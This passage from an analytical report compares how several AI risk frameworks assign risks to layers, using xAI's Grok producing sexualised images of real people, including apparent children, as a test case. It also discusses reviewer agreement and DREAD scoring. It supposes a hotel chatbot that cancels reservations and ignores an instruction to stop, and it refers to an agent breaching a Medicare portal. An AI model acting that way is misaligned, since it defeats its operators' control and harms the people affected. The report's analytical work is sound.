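OpenAI built and ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so complaints about the model and about its operator would have gone to the same company. Usually the developer and the operator are different companies, and then it matters where a framework places a risk. The table below shows where the five frameworks that cover a whole system place eight risks. Google marks several places for each risk, so its column gives the main area and the party that Google expects to act.

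| Risk | Alibaba Cloud and CAICT | TC260, version 3.0 | Cui and colleagues | IBM | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Training data | Inherent (data) | Language model | Training data | Data and infrastructure; creator |
| Hallucination | Model | Inherent (model) | Language model; output | Output | No entry |
| Bias | Model | Inherent (algorithm) | Language model; output | Training data; output | No entry |
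| Plugin flaw | System | Inherent (running environment); application (agents) | Toolchain | Agentic, in part | Application; consumer |
| Data leakage | Application; training data, with a lower rating | Inherent (data) | Language model; output | Training data; inference; output | Several areas; creator and consumer |
| Harmful content | Application | Application; inherent (data) if it is in the training set | Output | Output | Model (output handling); consumer |
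| User misuse | Application | Application | Input; output | Output | No general entry |
| Loss of control | No key risk | Inherent (model); derivative | No entry | Agentic, in part | Application, as rogue actions; consumer |

AIR 2024 and AILuminate are not in the table because they do not trace risks to parts of a system.

The five frameworks differ least on poisoned data, which all of them assign to the people who build the model. The entry for Cui and colleagues looks different only because they count training data as part of the language model.

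Other differences could affect who pays when something goes wrong. For example, a hotel group might license a chatbot under a contract that makes the supplier responsible for "model risks" and the hotel for "application risks". The chatbot then insults a guest because nobody switched on the output filter. The four-layer map puts filters in the application layer, so the hotel pays. Google's map puts them in the model area, so the hotel could claim the cost from the supplier, even though Google expects the consumer, here the hotel, to deal with unchecked output. The two parties would avoid this dispute if the contract stated who was responsible for the filter.

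The frameworks differ on hallucination mostly in viewpoint. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT record where an invented answer begins, and IBM records where it appears. IBM's placement would be of more practical help to the hotel, which can't retrain the model but can check its answers against the price list. The supplier would get more from Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's placement.

The disagreement over loss of control is more serious. Suppose the chatbot starts cancelling reservations and ignores an instruction to stop. TC260 treats this as a flaw in the model, which makes it the supplier's responsibility, while Google expects the consumer, here the hotel, to mitigate rogue actions. In practice, both companies have to act. The four-layer map has no key risk for loss of control, so a hotel that relied on it might not have asked about this before signing.

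### Grok's images of real people

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress or sexualise people in photographs. A user could reply to someone's post with a short instruction, and Grok would publish the altered picture in the same thread. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users did this to pictures of children as well as adults. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the scandal to January 2026, when it became widely known, and lists celebrities and politicians among the victims.

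The usual figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the approximately 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 such images of children, which is too strong for an estimate. The figure implies about 100 of them in the sample, so sampling error alone allows a true total from about 18,000 to 28,000. The three million can also include several pictures of one person, pictures of people who agreed, and pictures of people who do not exist, so it is not a count of victims. The scale is still not in doubt, and even the lowest plausible figure for children is appalling.

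X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January, its Safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 7 January, Jaruszewski reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of prominent women and minors (*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, 2026).

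The company then changed the product, limiting Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers on 9 January. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not change the tool itself. In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal. In June 2026, however, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. Removing existing images is a separate task from preventing new ones, and it does not involve the model.

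Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. That month Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, which can lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks before introducing a feature likely to affect those risks critically.

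In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it published an update on the Grok investigation. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce existing ones, and argues that the Digital Services Act should have helped prevent the scandal.

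### One incident, eight classifications

| Framework | Where the incident belongs | What a reviewer would notice | What a reviewer could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud and CAICT | Application: harmful output and malicious use | Filters and account suspensions are separate remedies | The person in the photograph |
| TC260, version 3.0 | Application; perhaps also inherent, as unreliable safety mechanisms | The huge scale, which raises the grade | Whether the company or its users should act first |
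| China's content standard | Pornography; violations of other people's rights | A picture can be indecent and also violate someone's rights | A model can fail on one subject and still pass |
| Cui and colleagues | Input: unsafe prompts; output: harmful content | There were two chances to block each picture | The automatic publication |
| IBM | Output: nonconsensual use | The person did not agree | The photograph had entered as input |
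| Google | Insecure model output | Nobody properly checked the picture before it went out | The harm to people outside the company |
| AIR 2024 | Non-consensual nudity; child sexual abuse | Exactly which rule the picture breaks | Why the system made it |
| AILuminate | Child sexual exploitation; for adults, sex-related crimes, privacy or sexual content | Images of children are never an operator's choice | Everything visual, because the grades come from text |

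None of these classifications is wrong, but some would guide an investigator poorly. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's entry for malicious use is for misuse of a system that works as intended. It fits what many of Grok's users did, and also X's first response, which was to threaten those users. But a system that publishes 190 sexualised pictures a minute should not count as working properly, and X's later changes were all to the product.

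The four-layer map has a better entry under system logic flaws, which include mistakes in permissions and business rules, though few people would look there. X let any user alter a photograph that a stranger had posted and publish the result under the stranger's post. If a reviewer treats this as a permissions mistake, an obvious remedy is to let people decide whether others may edit their pictures. That would have protected many victims even if the model never refused such requests, but not people whose photographs a harasser uploaded himself.

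The prompts fit awkwardly into the input module of Cui and colleagues, which divides risky prompts into unsafe requests from benign users and adversarial prompts clearly intended to attack the model. Many of Grok's users were not benign, but they did not attack the model either, since they asked openly and it complied. Google's entry for prompt injection does not fit either, because a jailbreak has to get past a refusal and Grok did not refuse.

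Google's map helps locate the missing check, but its division of responsibility between model creator and model consumer adds nothing here, because xAI was both. The division would matter if another social network had licensed Grok and added its own edit button.

The frameworks' largest omission is the victims. Most of them had only posted an ordinary photograph, and some may never have used Grok or X. IBM comes closest to including them, because its entry on nonconsensual use depends on whether the person agreed. Li and colleagues (2025) sort 499 incidents by the type of harm, how it happened and who experienced it, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Their scheme would record the person in the photograph as the one harmed.

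Volume also changes which remedy is good enough. A filter that stopped 99% of three million sexualised pictures over 11 days would still let 30,000 through. A second filter with the same success rate could reduce that to 300, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes, and filters trained on similar pictures usually make similar ones. Removing the public edit button would have cut the number of attempts. Of the frameworks in the table, only TC260's has a grading system that treats scale of use as a separate factor.

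### A typical framework covers a third of the field

The most thorough attempt to compare taxonomies is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have updated since August 2024. In the version published in March 2026, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorts each by cause and by kind of harm. The cause categories record whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether it is on purpose, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The harm categories are seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

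Slattery and colleagues started their list of domains with six areas from a 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. They tried to place every risk in those areas, then revised the list until the remaining risks fit. Those remaining risks mostly concerned unsafe or unreliable AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition and failures of governance. The first two are much of what a layered framework adds to a list of harms.

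The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, or about a third, with a range of one to 20. MIT IDE reported almost the same average, 34%, for the first version of the repository, which held 43 frameworks. Average coverage has therefore hardly changed after two years of new taxonomies, although the broadest framework now covers 83% of subdomains, up from 70%. Only 7% of frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems.

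Low coverage is not always a fault, because a company can combine two narrow frameworks. A subdomain also counts the same whether a framework discusses it in one sentence or a whole chapter. The count is therefore better as evidence against a claim that one framework covers everything than as a way to rank frameworks. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English, so the figures do not cover Chinese-language work such as the four-layer map.

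The timing figures are more directly relevant to layers. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest span both or have no clear time. Much of the literature therefore describes what happens once people are using a system, and engineers who want to know what to repair in the training data will find far less material.

The Grok incident is hard to place in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts "humiliating or sexual imagery" under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but child sexual abuse material under exposure to toxic content. Pictures that users made with the same Grok feature would therefore go into different domains depending on the victim's age. The numbering also varies, with fraud listed as subdomain 4.2 on the website but 4.3 in the paper, where 4.2 means cyberattacks and weapons.

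The incident is easier to classify under the causal scheme, as human, intentional and after deployment. That describes what the users did but leaves out the decision to release the feature without adequate safeguards, which people at the company made before deployment, presumably without wanting this result. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together, and they coded 21% of risks as "other", the category for such cases and for unclear ones.

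### Testing the model, the user and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) uses layers differently, as levels at which to test a system rather than places where a fault begins. The capability layer covers what the system does when tested in isolation. The human interaction layer covers how people use the system and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. The paper argues that capability tests are necessary but can't establish safety, because harm also depends on who uses a system and where.

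A simple capability test for Grok would have been to ask it to undress 1,000 consenting adults in photographs and count the refusals. The equivalent test with pictures of children is illegal in many countries, so testers need special permission or an indirect method. To test human interaction, testers could have given the edit button to a few thousand users for a week and recorded what they asked for. Unlike the first test, this might have shown that every picture posted in a public thread also advertised the feature to everyone who saw it. A study of systemic impact would take longer and might measure whether women posted fewer photographs of themselves a year later.

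Such studies are rare. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh et al., 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most examined the model and paid little attention to its users or setting. The content tests in the Chinese standard, M3-SafetyBench, AIR-Bench and AILuminate also belong to the capability layer, because each involves sending prompts and grading replies. The experiments with drivers of automated cars are a good example for second-layer studies to follow, because the researchers watched what people did.

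The reason is probably time and effort more than disagreement. A laboratory can grade 12,000 answers in a day with software, but it has to recruit people for a study of behaviour and wait for social effects to appear. Some effects are visible only after release, when it is too late to prevent them. Even so, a capability test would have shown xAI that its model would comply, without a study of society, and given it enough reason to delay the launch.

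### Would two reviewers choose the same layer?

A regulator who wants to count incidents by layer needs reviewers who sort them in the same way. Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance, matters most when nearly all cases belong to one category. Suppose two reviewers sort the same 100 chatbot incidents:

| | Second reviewer: application | Second reviewer: another layer |
|---|---|---|
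| First reviewer: application | 82 | 8 |
| First reviewer: another layer | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 incidents, but each of them puts 90% in the application layer, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than sorting at random in the same proportions. They agree on only two of the 18 incidents that at least one of them placed in another layer.

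In practice, reviewers who have seen different evidence are likely to place the same incident in different layers. The Grok pictures appeared in the application layer, so a reviewer who had read only the news would place them there. One who had seen the permissions settings might choose the system layer, and one who had seen the model's training might choose the model layer.

No published study appears to have tested whether independent reviewers assign the same incidents to the same layer. In the repository, one person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether outsiders can use their categories reliably. Two of them agreed on 21 of 23 articles (91%) in a trial of which articles to include, but that trial did not test how they categorized risks. Since very few articles in the search were relevant, two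 people could also have agreed on most of them by rejecting nearly all of them.

A proper, inexpensive test could have five reviewers sort 200 incidents under two or three frameworks, first from news reports and then with the technical findings. If agreement rose sharply in the second round, the categories would be sound and the reviewers would only need better information, but if it stayed low, the definitions would need work.

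### Jia and colleagues' two dimensions

Jia and colleagues, most of them at Guangzhou University, see a more basic problem than definitions. They call existing schemes fragmented because some researchers trace technical causes, others describe social harm, and few connect the two. They are broadly right, but the distinction is hard to apply, even in their own sorting of the literature. They cite AIR 2024 among the works on technical causes, although its categories come from what governments and companies forbid.

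Their remedy is to sort each case first by whether someone outside the system triggered it on purpose. If so, the risk belongs to application security. Otherwise it belongs to internal safety, as when a model invents a fact or repeats a stereotype. These two dimensions contain nine categories and 28 types.

Jia and colleagues based the scheme on incidents and research findings from January 2021 to December 2024, describing each on a standard "risk label card". The card records the trigger, the reach of the harm, how hard it is to detect and prevent, and details of the model and its setting. Six language models filled in the cards, and software compared their answers. Three human experts reviewed only the cards on which the models disagreed, and two more handled disputes. The team kept 523 cards, with 255 under internal safety and 268 under application security.

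They then score each risk from 1 to 9 on the five factors of DREAD: damage (Da), reproducibility (R), exploitability (E), affected users (A) and discoverability (Di). Two formulas combine the scores:

- Impact = 0.6Da + 0.4A
- Probability = 0.4R + 0.4E + 0.2Di

A result above 7 counts as severe impact or frequent occurrence, and a result from 1 to 3 counts as minor impact or occasional occurrence. A grid combines the impact and occurrence ratings into a grade of high, medium or low.

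Jia and colleagues' worked example is a search engine's chatbot that answered 500 questions about 50 common prescription drugs. Only 54% of its answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious injury or death. They score damage and affected users at 9, reproducibility at 7, exploitability at 8 and discoverability at 6. These scores give an impact of 9 and a probability of 7.2, for a high grade. This probability measures how easily the fault occurs, not how many patients ask such questions and act on the answers.

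The Grok incident is a fair test of Jia and colleagues' scheme because it happened after the last of their cases. The first step works well. Users deliberately caused the harm, so the incident belongs to application security, and two reviewers would probably agree on that more readily than on a layer. The next step, choosing among the 18 types of application risk, is harder. Those types include tricking a model into a task it should refuse, and breaking a licence to set up a separate service for illegal content, but Grok's users did neither. They made open requests that the product granted, and the scheme has no type for that.

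The score depends on whether the people in the photographs count under the fourth factor, affected users. Damage is clearly 9, and so are reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability, since anyone could do it and everyone could see it. If the people in the photographs count, the fourth factor could also be 9, and the grade is high. If a reviewer counts only users and gives a score of 4 or less, impact falls to 7 or below and the grade drops to medium. A sensible reviewer would include the victims, but the instructions should make that explicit.

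Another problem is that Jia and colleagues' formula gives a risk a lower probability score when it is hard to find, even though they explain that poisoned training data is especially dangerous because people can hardly detect it. Take a severe flaw that scores 3 for both reproducibility and exploitability. If it is obvious (discoverability 9), its probability is 4.2 and its grade is high. If it is well hidden (discoverability 1), its probability is 2.6 and its grade is medium. The lower score makes sense when an attacker has to find the weakness first, but not when a fault harms people while nobody notices.

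Several of the eight risks in the comparison table also don't fit well into the two dimensions. Hallucination and bias fit easily under internal safety. Poisoned data falls under application security because an outsider causes it, although the other frameworks place it in the data or the model. Data leakage can go under either category, depending on whether somebody tried to extract the data. Neither a flaw in a plugin's code nor loss of control has its own type. Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks to specialists because, they argue, today's models still run in controlled environments, an assumption that the Medicare breach makes hard to accept. An early passage puts mistaken use under application security, but the final definition excludes it by requiring an intention to attack.

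This framework has better evidence of reliability than most. In a trial of 100 cases, kappa rose from 0.74 with people alone to 0.89 with the combined method, and both values are high. But reviewers who correct the same AI draft tend to agree, including on its mistakes, and the team kept only cards in which it had high confidence. The kappa figures measure agreement on the cards in general, not on the choice of dimension or type.

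Three other experts then applied the scheme to seven AI applications. Jia and colleagues report coverage above 85% and accuracy above 87%, but their table lists scores of 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5, with agreement between the experts of 0.85 and 0.87. The percentages may be these agreement figures, mislabeled as coverage and accuracy. Seven applications are also too few to show that 28 types work.

The cards are the most useful part of the proposal because they record cause, trigger and harm together instead of forcing a choice between them. The two dimensions are less useful for deciding who must act. For application security, Jia and colleagues recommend keeping attackers out with filters, permissions and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. Filters would have helped with Grok, but most of the people asking for the pictures were ordinary account holders using a feature that X had given them.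 A card for this incident would need another field to record who decided to offer the feature and what they had tested first.
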